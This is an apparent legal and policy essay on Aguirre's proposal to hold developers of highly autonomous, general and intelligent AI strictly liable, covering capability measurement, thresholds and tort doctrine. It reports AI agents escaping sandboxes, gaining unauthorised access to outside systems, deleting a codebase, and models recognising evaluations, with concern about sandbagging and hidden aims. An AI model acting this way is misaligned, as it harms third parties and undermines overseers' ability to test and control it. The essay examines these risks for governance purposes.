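Aguirre recommends tool AI instead of AGI. Tool AI includes systems he considers among the least problematic, such as an auction bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo. It also includes more powerful products, such as a highly capable general model that only answers questions.

Aguirre argues that tools of this kind can deliver most of what people want. The world already has nuclear physicists, he reasons, so it needs software that helps them rather than a digital replacement. In Keep the Future Human, he quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought GPT-4-generation models could power 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth even if nobody trained anything larger. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but replies that humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, whereas it might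 not be able to undo a mistake. This argument is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but it offers little to someone who is already ill.

The premise is weaker for work that people want to hand over completely. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investment, where a language model can explain a strategy and an agent can carry out the trades. Many customers would pay more for the agent because it saves them the work.

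A developer who removes general knowledge from an AI system to keep it narrow could also make it more dangerous. Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough, even though driving looks like a narrow task. For example, the car may have to recognise that a ball rolling into the road could have a child behind it.

A developer could also keep all three traits by proving that people can control the system. Aguirre hopes that engineers will be able to prove mathematically that, for example, an off switch always works. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the most advanced models.

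### Turning a passive model into an agent

The fourth premise is the weakest. Aguirre writes that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers", programs that pass the model's output to other software and feed the results back to it. *How are AI agents used?* likewise attributes an agent's autonomy to the way someone configures the system, not to the tools it can access. The developer of a passive model may have no control over that configuration.

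Aguirre's definition allows for this by including systems that someone "can easily" make autonomous. He still lists GPT-4 as a non-example, although people had built wrappers around it. He explains that GPT-4 was passive largely because the models of the time were mostly not competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions.

He uses a calculation to show how quickly this can change. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of finishing the task is then *p*²⁰.

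| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

These figures assume the model never notices and fixes its own errors, so the real ones could be higher. Even so, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Someone can therefore make a system more autonomous by putting a better model in the same wrapper, without changing the design.

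The traits are therefore not independent. As general models become more intelligent, fewer of them will stay passive after modest modification, and it may be very hard to build an expert chatbot that cannot easily be turned into an agent. Aguirre partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that pushing hard on any one trait tends to raise the others.

As remedies, he suggests that developers could train "myopic" models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would probably make a model less useful, since tasks such as long mathematical proofs also need planning. Anyone who can retrain an oracle could also try to remove its reluctance. If neither remedy works well, a developer who wants to avoid strict liability will have to make the model narrower or weaker.

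### Joining narrow tools together

The combination could also emerge when systems that each lack it work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls this patchwork AGI. Even if no single agent can produce a financial analysis, one could collect the figures, another could build the forecast and a third could write the report. Shared communication standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier for agents from different companies to work together. A network with enough narrow agents could do almost anything a person can.

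Each developer could then claim the safe harbour for narrow systems, and each claim might be correct. This would leave a gap because, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out, checking every agent does not establish that the system they form is safe.

Aguirre recommends building systems out of parts. He cites designs by the researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple in which no component comes close to AGI and people can follow what passes between the components. Only the whole system would be highly general and capable, and humans would control it. Aguirre wants human understanding to take priority even if AI systems might communicate more efficiently in a form that people cannot read. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives one reason for such designs, which is that separate subsystems that know nothing of one another may be less able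 to evade oversight, though researchers had done little to test the idea.

The same architecture can therefore be a safeguard or a patchwork AGI, depending on whether people can see and stop what happens between the parts. Aguirre's compute rules already treat the parts as one system, because they count every neural network that contributes to an output, but his safe harbours have no such rule. A statute could add one by assessing the system as assembled and making the assembler apply for the safe harbour. This would work for a company that connects twenty tools and sells the result, but not for a network that forms as agents find and hire one another, because nobody assembled it.

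### The traits as design limits

The 2025 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities uses Aguirre's scheme to guide research and does not propose a liability rule. It reproduces his diagram of the three traits, credits him, and describes systems with all three as the hardest to align or control. According to the agenda, a self-driving car better than any human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it lacks generality. The agenda proposes research on ways to limit each trait. It does not treat the full combination as the only danger, since it describes risk as generally increasing with each trait.

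More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the revised edition of July 2026. It keeps the diagram but replaces some of the broad research aims with methods that developers can apply to existing models.

| Trait to limit | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Train systems that have little or no agency | Confine agents to a "sandbox" that restricts what they can affect |
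| Generality | Restrict a model's knowledge to exclude risky domains | Suppress a model's abilities in specific high-risk fields |
| Intelligence | Limit a model's competence within a domain | Use a model no more capable than the task and its dangers warrant |

The new methods are more practical, but they would seldom qualify a developer for one of Aguirre's safe harbours. The case for sandboxes rests on accidents such as one in July 2025, when an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. A sandbox would have limited the damage. But in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, a sandbox reduces a system's efficacy, not its autonomy, and an operator can remove it in an afternoon. A model that has lost its knowledge of biological weapons can still write contracts and debug software, so it would not count as narrow.

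Suppressing dangerous knowledge helps with the virology system, which Aguirre's combination does not cover, but it is hard to make the suppression last. The 2026 edition reports that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by someone determined to restore the knowledge. In one experiment, filtering the dangerous material out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant as methods applied after training did.

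According to the same edition, agents often comply with harmful requests that the underlying model would refuse as a chatbot. A developer who shows that a chatbot is safe has therefore shown little about the safety of an agent someone else builds from the same model, and an auditor would have to test the two separately.

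## How the three traits would be measured

Aguirre's definitions of the traits contain no numbers. An agency applying them would have to choose a test for each trait and a score that counts as strong. Researchers already publish tests of roughly the right kind, but they did not design them to determine liability for accidents.

### Autonomy

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by the research non-profit METR. METR gives an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, and finds out how long human experts need for each one. It then fits a curve to the results:

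*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

*P* is the agent's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. If *h* is eight hours and β is 1, the agent would complete a two-hour task 80% of the time and a 32-hour task 20% of the time.

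According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But the agent has to complete every step by itself, so a long horizon is good evidence of the ability Aguirre describes to carry out many-step tasks without oversight.

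Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

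Other researchers grade autonomy by how much is left for a person to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs each step, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency stop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale also rates a system as configured.

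Such a scale is easy to apply, since an inspector can read the settings and watch the product work, but it is also easy to manipulate. A company could add an approval button on the day of the inspection and turn the user from an observer into an approver without changing the model. Aguirre's definition covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous, so an agency should test the most independent version that a competent customer could build, and the time horizon is better suited to that test.

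### Generality

Aguirre's definition of generality includes a wide scope and the ability to learn new tasks, and these need separate tests.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a measure of generality in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). It covers ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, vision, memory and speed, drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each counts for 10% of the total, and a system scores 100% if it matches a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories.

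Aguirre lists GPT-4, which scored 27% on this scale, as strong in generality, so his threshold for "strong" must be 27% or lower. A developer could not avoid that rating by pointing out that its model forgets each conversation, because GPT-4 had the same weakness.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new by placing it in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% for the new model.

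A program built only for puzzle games might do well on ARC-AGI-3 but be unable to write a letter, so an agency would also need to measure scope.

### Intelligence

Aguirre compares a system with human experts, so the most useful tests are those that experts have also taken. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Keep the Future Human gives an average score of 70% for human experts, 56% for GPT-4o and 88% for o3.

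When the leading models score close to full marks on a test of this kind, researchers call it saturated and write a harder one. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. Its replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, was already moving toward saturation, with the best score rising from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by the time of Google's Gemini 3.1. Saturation makes it much harder for researchers to rank models, but it matters less for a liability rule, which only has to establish whether a system is above the expert mark.

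The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model does better the further its capability exceeds the difficulty. It then finds the values that best fit all known results, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

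The index would make a poor legal threshold. It compares models with one another, and no score on it corresponds to human expertise. Scores can also change after they are published. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above Lee's figure, presumably because it had more results to fit. If a statute had set the threshold at 168, the model would have crossed it without changing.

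Written tests with known answers also leave out much of what experts do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

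### The leading models of late 2026

In March 2025 Aguirre described the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence as "currently unique to humans", but by the end of 2026 companies were selling subscriptions to AI systems with all three traits.

| Trait | Systems Aguirre lists as strong | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomous vehicles, robots, trading bots | Completes software tasks that take a person about a working week; operates a computer by itself |
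| Generality | GPT-4, MuZero | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; the same model fills in tax forms, designs circuit boards and develops games |
| Intelligence | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics |

Early users of GPT-6 Astra described much the same thing. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model a fully capable AI engineer that could train models, debug whole systems and direct other agents. OpenAI made it available to ChatGPT subscribers on Plus or higher plans and to companies that build products on it.

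Claude Fable 5.2 very probably qualifies too. Epoch gave it a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026 and reported a week later that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

A developer contesting this would do best to dispute the finding on intelligence. Hong's results suggest that the models do not yet match experts across a broad range of work. Aguirre also sets a demanding standard elsewhere in his essay, where he says an expert-level general system would produce "technical work you can count on". But he lists o3 as strong in intelligence, and the models of late 2026 are far better than o3. They would therefore count as strong too, unless a legislature set the threshold above o3's level.

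Strict liability begins well below Aguirre's threshold for full AGI, so the developer could truthfully object that its model is not AGI and still have to pay for all the harm its agent did.

The rule would therefore cover the leading AI companies' main products from its first day, although Aguirre conceived it for future systems. Whether it could bind them in practice depends partly on the compute safe harbour. At its highest permitted limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the safe harbour would be open to most of Anthropic's 2026 models but not to Grok 4. No model is publicly known to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's outright cap.

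Developers seldom publish the total number of operations for each model, so some models could still be over the cap. A cluster equivalent to 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of its peak speed, would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 72 days. The largest companies can afford that, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether one had done it.

### Drawing a line through a continuous trait

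All three traits come in degrees, but the developer is either strictly liable or not. Suppose a statute treats a time horizon of eight hours as strong autonomy. For an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented, a developer would owe nothing if its agent measured 7.9 hours and full damages if it measured 8.1 hours, even though the agent would be about equally dangerous either way. A developer just below the threshold would therefore have a reason to stop improving its agent, or to stop measuring it carefully.

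Nobody can measure the horizon precisely. Cotra reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few long tasks have reliable human times. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the growth rate held up well under different assumptions, but that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that AI R&D-relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

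One way to handle the uncertainty is to use Aguirre's burden of proof, which would require the developer to show that a system is below the line. The top of the interval would then have to be below it. Opus 4.6, whose interval extends to 66 hours, would not qualify as weak in autonomy under an eight-hour rule. Its developer would have an incentive to pay for better tests to narrow the interval, which is probably the right incentive.

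The choice of cutoff also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislature should avoid setting the cutoff between two and 30 minutes, because a trivial improvement could move a system across it.

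Under a graduated rule, liability would rise in steps instead of all at once. For example, a developer in a middle band could pay for half of any harm that occurred without negligence, and a developer above it could pay for all of it. This would reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold, but it would create more thresholds to dispute. A single threshold with a strong presumption against the developer seems more workable to start with.

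### Tools, effort and unreliable performance

A score depends on the model's tools as well as the model itself. METR runs each model in a scaffold, or wrapper, which it chooses and adjusts on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, so the ranking of the two models also depends on the setup.

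A developer applying for a safe harbour would want its model to score low, whereas companies normally work hard to get high scores. It could test the model with a poor scaffold, cut off its attempts early, or put little effort into the test. An agency should therefore require the best publicly available tools and ample computing power, and let rival firms or independent researchers submit higher scores. If one of them easily gets a much higher score, the agency should reject the developer's figure.

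Simplified tests can also exaggerate how well a system performs in ordinary use. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking, whereas real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with internal figures for actual work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

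Naam's comparison means that a statute has to name the kind of work as well as the number of hours, because an eight-hour horizon on well-specified programming tasks is a very different threshold from one on an engineer's usual workload. The comparison concerns projections, however, so it does not show that METR's direct measurements are wrong by the same factor.

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was close to 50%, but its success rate was near 50% on relatively few of the tasks. A court would want to know whether the agent commits the harmful act every time or once in fifty attempts.

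Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, measures this unevenness. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that at least one model got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average score fell to 86%. Most of the errors came from misreading images.

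A developer might cite such lapses as proof that its model is below expert level. Under Appendix D they should carry little weight, because Aguirre measures intelligence by what a system does best. An agent that can break into a bank's network nine times out of ten is dangerous even if it miscounts the chairs in a photograph. The lapses matter much more when a developer claims that its system is controllable, because the agency then needs to know the system's worst behavior rather than its average.

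### Models that recognise tests

Testing relies on a system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is examining it, which is increasingly doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

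A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, and the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 hid anything. But an agency could no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue after release. In the revised Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask for research on evaluations that still work when a model knows about them. They are concerned about models that understate their harmful abilities ("sandbagging") or conceal bad aims.

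Sandbagging would undermine claims that a system is weak, and concealment would undermine claims that it is controllable. Both make it more likely that a dangerous system is wrongly exempted from strict liability. A claim that a system is narrow is somewhat safer if it relies on what the developer trained the system to do, since an auditor can inspect the training data.

Realistic test environments can help. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or implausible responses from software tools can reveal to a system that it is being tested. An agency could also use records from deployment, such as how often an agent completes long jobs for paying customers. Those records exist only after release, so a new model might need a provisional classification for its first few months.

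### The costs of a wrong classification

If an agency wrongly includes a harmless system, the developer faces strict liability instead of ordinary negligence law. Damages will be low if the system really is harmless, but the developer still has to buy insurance and hire lawyers, and it may abandon a useful product. For example, if a small firm makes an assistant for rural clinics and its insurer cannot tell whether strict liability applies, the premium might push the assistant's price beyond what the clinics can pay.

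Wrongly excluding a dangerous system means its victims must prove negligence, and it reduces the developer's reason to avoid the risk. This error is most serious where the system can do the most damage. It is also harder to undo, because a disaster is irreversible, whereas an agency can correct a mistaken inclusion by granting a safe harbour the next year.

Including a system is the better choice when the probability that it has all three traits is greater than *I* / (*I* + *E*), where *I* is the cost of wrongly including it and *E* is the cost of wrongly excluding it. If wrongly including a system would cost $20 million and wrongly excluding it would cost $180 million, the agency should include any system with more than a 10% chance of having all three traits.

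This supports Aguirre's decision to put the burden of proof on the developer, at least for powerful general models. For small firms with modest products, *E* may be no larger than *I*, and the same presumption would do more harm than good. The compute safe harbour deals with many of those cases with little effort.

### Who should decide

In an American damages trial, a jury could decide whether a system had the three traits. The jury would have the advantage of seeing what the system did in the world, undistorted by test conditions. But it would also know the outcome, and jurors who have just heard how an agent emptied a pension fund may find it hard to believe that the agent was weak in any of the traits. Two juries could also classify the same model differently, and the developer would learn whether its model had the traits only years after deciding to release it.

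An accredited auditor would give an answer sooner and understand the tests better, but would depend on the company for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact non-public information. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and to state which of them depended on redacted evidence. This arrangement is respectable for a voluntary assessment, but in a lawsuit it would leave a victim trying to challenge a safe harbour unable to check the reasoning behind it.

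A regulator could demand the same evidence from every company and keep trade secrets confidential without letting developers decide what to disclose. It could also publish one classification for each model, so that customers, insurers and courts would all use the same list. But companies would lobby it, and it might lack staff who understand the systems. It would also struggle to keep up, because an important new model can arrive every few months and METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a time horizon evaluation, not counting any hearing or appeal.

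The best arrangement would probably use a regulator, auditors and juries. The regulator would choose the tests, set the thresholds and issue the classification. Auditors would run the tests. The regulator would assign them to companies so that they could not compete for business by being lenient. A jury would decide whether the system caused the harm and how large the loss was. If the incident showed that the system had abilities the tests had missed, the victim could ask the court to set the classification aside.

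### Compute as a substitute

Compute avoids most of these difficulties. An auditor can estimate a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved and the running time. For 20,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, the calculation is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An auditor can check a compute figure against chip purchases and electricity bills. A model that behaves differently when tested cannot change the figure, and a developer cannot lower it by choosing a bad scaffold. This is largely why compute appeals to legislators, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill uses a compute threshold.

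Even so, counting operations requires rules. Aguirre notes that the speed of AI hardware can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on arithmetic precision and chip design, so he proposes counting in 16-bit operations, with conversion factors for other formats. Without such rules, a developer training in a lower-precision format could report whichever figure suited it.

The larger problem is that the number is a weak indicator of what a system can do. By Aguirre's figures, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, and a later model of comparable quality needed about a tenth of that. Training has also become more efficient, as Anthropic's recent models show.

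Computation during use can also make up for computation during training. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each question of an earlier ARC-AGI test. People can answer such questions in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching their speed would take roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A model's training total is the same whether it works on a question for a second or an hour. Aguirre's separate limit on operating speed partly accounts for this, but a slow system can still do expert work if given enough time.

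Training compute is most useful for deciding which models to test. A regulator could require developers to submit every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the test results would determine liability. Developers of very small models would avoid the expense of testing, while a large but harmless model could still be exempted from strict liability based on its results. The regulator would also need the power to require tests of models below the threshold, because narrow experts such as AlphaFold and general agents built with better algorithms can fall under it.

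## Whether building such systems is an abnormally dangerous activity

Even if everyone agrees that a system is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, courts need a reason to hold a careful developer liable. Aguirre's proposed statute would provide one by classifying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. If judges could classify it that way themselves, victims would not have to wait for a statute.

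### Where the category comes from

In 1860–61, water from Rylands' mill reservoir in Lancashire flooded Fletcher's coal mine. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, Justice Blackburn ruled that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He compared the water to straying cattle and dangerous animals. The owner could avoid liability only with an excuse, such as the victim's own fault or an act of God.

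The House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) upheld the result, but Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later courts took to mean special uses that increase the danger to others. American judges gradually turned this rule about land into one about activities. The Second Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's guidance of 1977, lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

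- Risk: how likely the activity is to harm people or property.
- Gravity: how serious the harm is likely to be.
- Care: whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk.
- Common usage: whether many people in the community do it.
- Place: whether the location is unsuitable.
- Value: whether the danger outweighs the benefit to the community.

Under the Third Restatement of 2010, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Because these are the only conditions, even a very useful activity can qualify.

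Weil told AXRP that a judge deciding whether building such systems is abnormally dangerous would have to consider each step and each company in the chain separately. The judge could therefore classify training and deployment differently.

### Training

Building such a system becomes dangerous when developers give the model tools and test what it can do, often long before release; the training run by itself hurts nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI (2026). LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and that Google revealed Gemini had hacked three companies.

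These incidents weaken the common objection that the dangers of AI were speculative, whereas the classic dangerous activities had already hurt people when judges classified them. But the known damage was slight. In the Hugging Face case, the data the agents took were answers to a benchmark. The incidents are good evidence that agents can escape, but much weaker evidence that an escape will kill or injure anyone.

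The argument about the gravity of the harm therefore still relies on prediction. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) says it is hard to describe a system as anything but highly risky if it could plausibly cause more than $500 million of damage and nobody knows how to make it safe. A judge could accept a small chance of a very large harm as enough, but experts disagree widely about how small the chance is.

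The easiest factor for the victim to establish is that the activity is not in common usage. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and Weil considers this part of the test clearly met. The activity's location matters less, since a data centre is about as dangerous to people on another continent as to its neighbours. The nearest equivalent to location is probably the network connection. Testing an expert hacking agent on computers with internet access, rather than isolated ones, is like blasting in a town when a desert was available.

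The value factor depends on whether the judge considers AI as a whole, which is plainly valuable, or only the value added by combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. If Aguirre is right that AI tools can provide most of AI's benefits, the judge should count only that added value, which is much smaller. A developer would resist this comparison, and the Third Restatement does not require it.

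### Deployment

Deployment exposes far more people to the system, but it is harder to classify as abnormally dangerous, partly because that category excludes activities in common usage. The Third Restatement treats electricity lines as in common usage even where a single company runs them, because they reach most homes. A judge could reason the same way about GPT-6 Astra, which runs in a few data centres but is available to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. That result would be perverse, because a dangerous agent would be less likely to attract strict liability the more widely its developer sold it.

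The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan makes the fullest case against using the category in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects common usage to become a bigger obstacle as more developers, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous abilities. He also notes that courts generally apply the category to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Judges have refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable, reasoning that the danger lies in the misuse of guns. If a thief used an AI agent to rob a bank, a court could say that the thief carried out the dangerous activity and the developer merely supplied the means.

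This argument is stronger for some forms of release than for others. A company that offers an agent through its own website still runs the agent on its own computers and can switch it off, so it is more like a zoo that charges for admission than a dealer who sells tigers. A company that publishes a model's weights is much more like the dealer. Existing doctrine might therefore be more lenient towards publishing weights, even though nobody can reverse that kind of release.

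Ramakrishnan doubts that judges could draw a workable line between dangerous abilities and ordinary ones. Attacking a power grid without human help seems abnormally dangerous, but finding flaws in sophisticated software is less clearly so, and finding them in simple software even less. He thinks the only sensible way to separate them is to compare risks and benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases. Aguirre's traits would avoid this problem because they do not depend on any particular dangerous ability. But they would also cover an expert agent whose developer lets it only plan holidays, and a judge applying the Restatements would be unlikely to call building one abnormally dangerous.

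### The spill at Blue Island

The most disputed factor is care, and the leading case on it arose from a chemical leak in a freight yard at Blue Island, near Chicago. American Cyanamid was shipping acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid it made, between two of its plants in a railway tank car that neither it nor the railway owned. Between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons escaped and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the trial judge's opinion, Moran's *Memorandum and Order*. The yard's owner, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up and sued Cyanamid.

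The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable. ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987) reports that he gave weight to the homes beside the yard and to the gravity of a spill, even if one was unlikely. Judge Richard Posner reversed the decision on appeal in the Seventh Circuit's *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). He reasoned that acrylonitrile does not eat through tank cars, so the leak must have happened because someone failed to maintain or inspect the car properly. Due care could have prevented it, he held, and the threat of a negligence claim was enough reason to take that care. He added that sending the chemical around Chicago would have meant a longer journey, possibly on worse track. Posner sent the case back for the railway to pursue its negligence claim.

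He also wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. Otherwise, the maker of any hazardous chemical could be strictly liable whenever someone else spilled it. An AI developer would quote this passage if a customer had been operating the agent.

By Posner's reasoning, the OpenAI breach is a rather poor example of why AI belongs in the category of abnormally dangerous activities, though Porcaro (2026) calls it a perfect one in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Porcaro himself says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. A better sandbox and closer monitoring might well have prevented or shortened the breach. It looks like a leak from a badly maintained tank car, and Hugging Face could reasonably sue for negligence.

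A developer might use every known safeguard and still have its agent break into a hospital's network by a method nobody had imagined. Weil argues, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, that negligence law fails here because no court could name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the agent may itself have been careless. Courts have said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use, and that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk.

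Ramakrishnan can be right about how far negligence reaches without making the category of abnormally dangerous activities unnecessary. If refraining from an activity always counted as reasonable care, care could eliminate every risk, and even blasting would not count as abnormally dangerous. A judge therefore has to take the activity as given and consider the risk that remains after the usual precautions. Strict liability would matter most when the decision to release an AI agent was reasonable but the agent harmed a hospital anyway.

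The judge would then have to decide how much risk remains, which no one can yet measure well. The victim has to persuade the court that strict liability applies, so uncertainty favours the developer. Under Aguirre's burden of proof, uncertainty would count against the developer instead.

The developer would still have to choose its defence carefully. If it says proper care prevents such accidents, the hospital's lawyers will ask why the developer did not prevent this one. But if it says nothing could have prevented the accident, it strengthens the argument for strict liability. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; the defendants said they had taken reasonable precautions. A developer's safest defence is that its precautions left only a small risk and the hospital was unlucky.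 A court that believed this could reject both the negligence and strict liability claims, unless it thought the possible harm was so severe that even a small risk was highly significant.

Posner's opinion is influential, but it does not bind most of the courts that would hear these cases. He was applying Illinois law, and each state has its own tort law. A state supreme court could decide to treat AI differently.

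### Explosives and tigers

Aguirre's comparison with explosives works well for the risk that remains after people take care, since a competent blaster can still send a rock through someone's roof. But blasters know from long experience what kind of accident to expect and how often it happens, and AI developers have little such experience. Also, the defendant in a blasting case is usually the person who set off the charge, not the company that made the dynamite.

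The Blue Island case weakens his comparison with hazardous transport. The Second Restatement also exempts common carriers, such as railways, when the law requires them to accept dangerous cargo. That exemption would not help an AI company, which can generally refuse dangerous customers.

Wild animals are the closest analogy to these systems. A tiger's keeper knows that it is dangerous without knowing what it will do next, and it can cause harm without anyone misusing it. Weil makes the same comparison in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. The comparison works best for an agent that its developer still controls, because an agent deployed to thousands of customers, unlike a tiger, can act in many places at once.

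The law on pets offers a narrower rule. A dog's owner is traditionally strictly liable only after learning that this particular dog is dangerous. A court could likewise hold a developer strictly liable if its own tests had shown that the model tends to break out of sandboxes. Judges would find this easier to accept than a rule covering every advanced agent, but it would punish the developers who test most thoroughly. Ramakrishnan warns that tort law already gives companies reasons not to investigate their products' risks.

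### Pollution and employers

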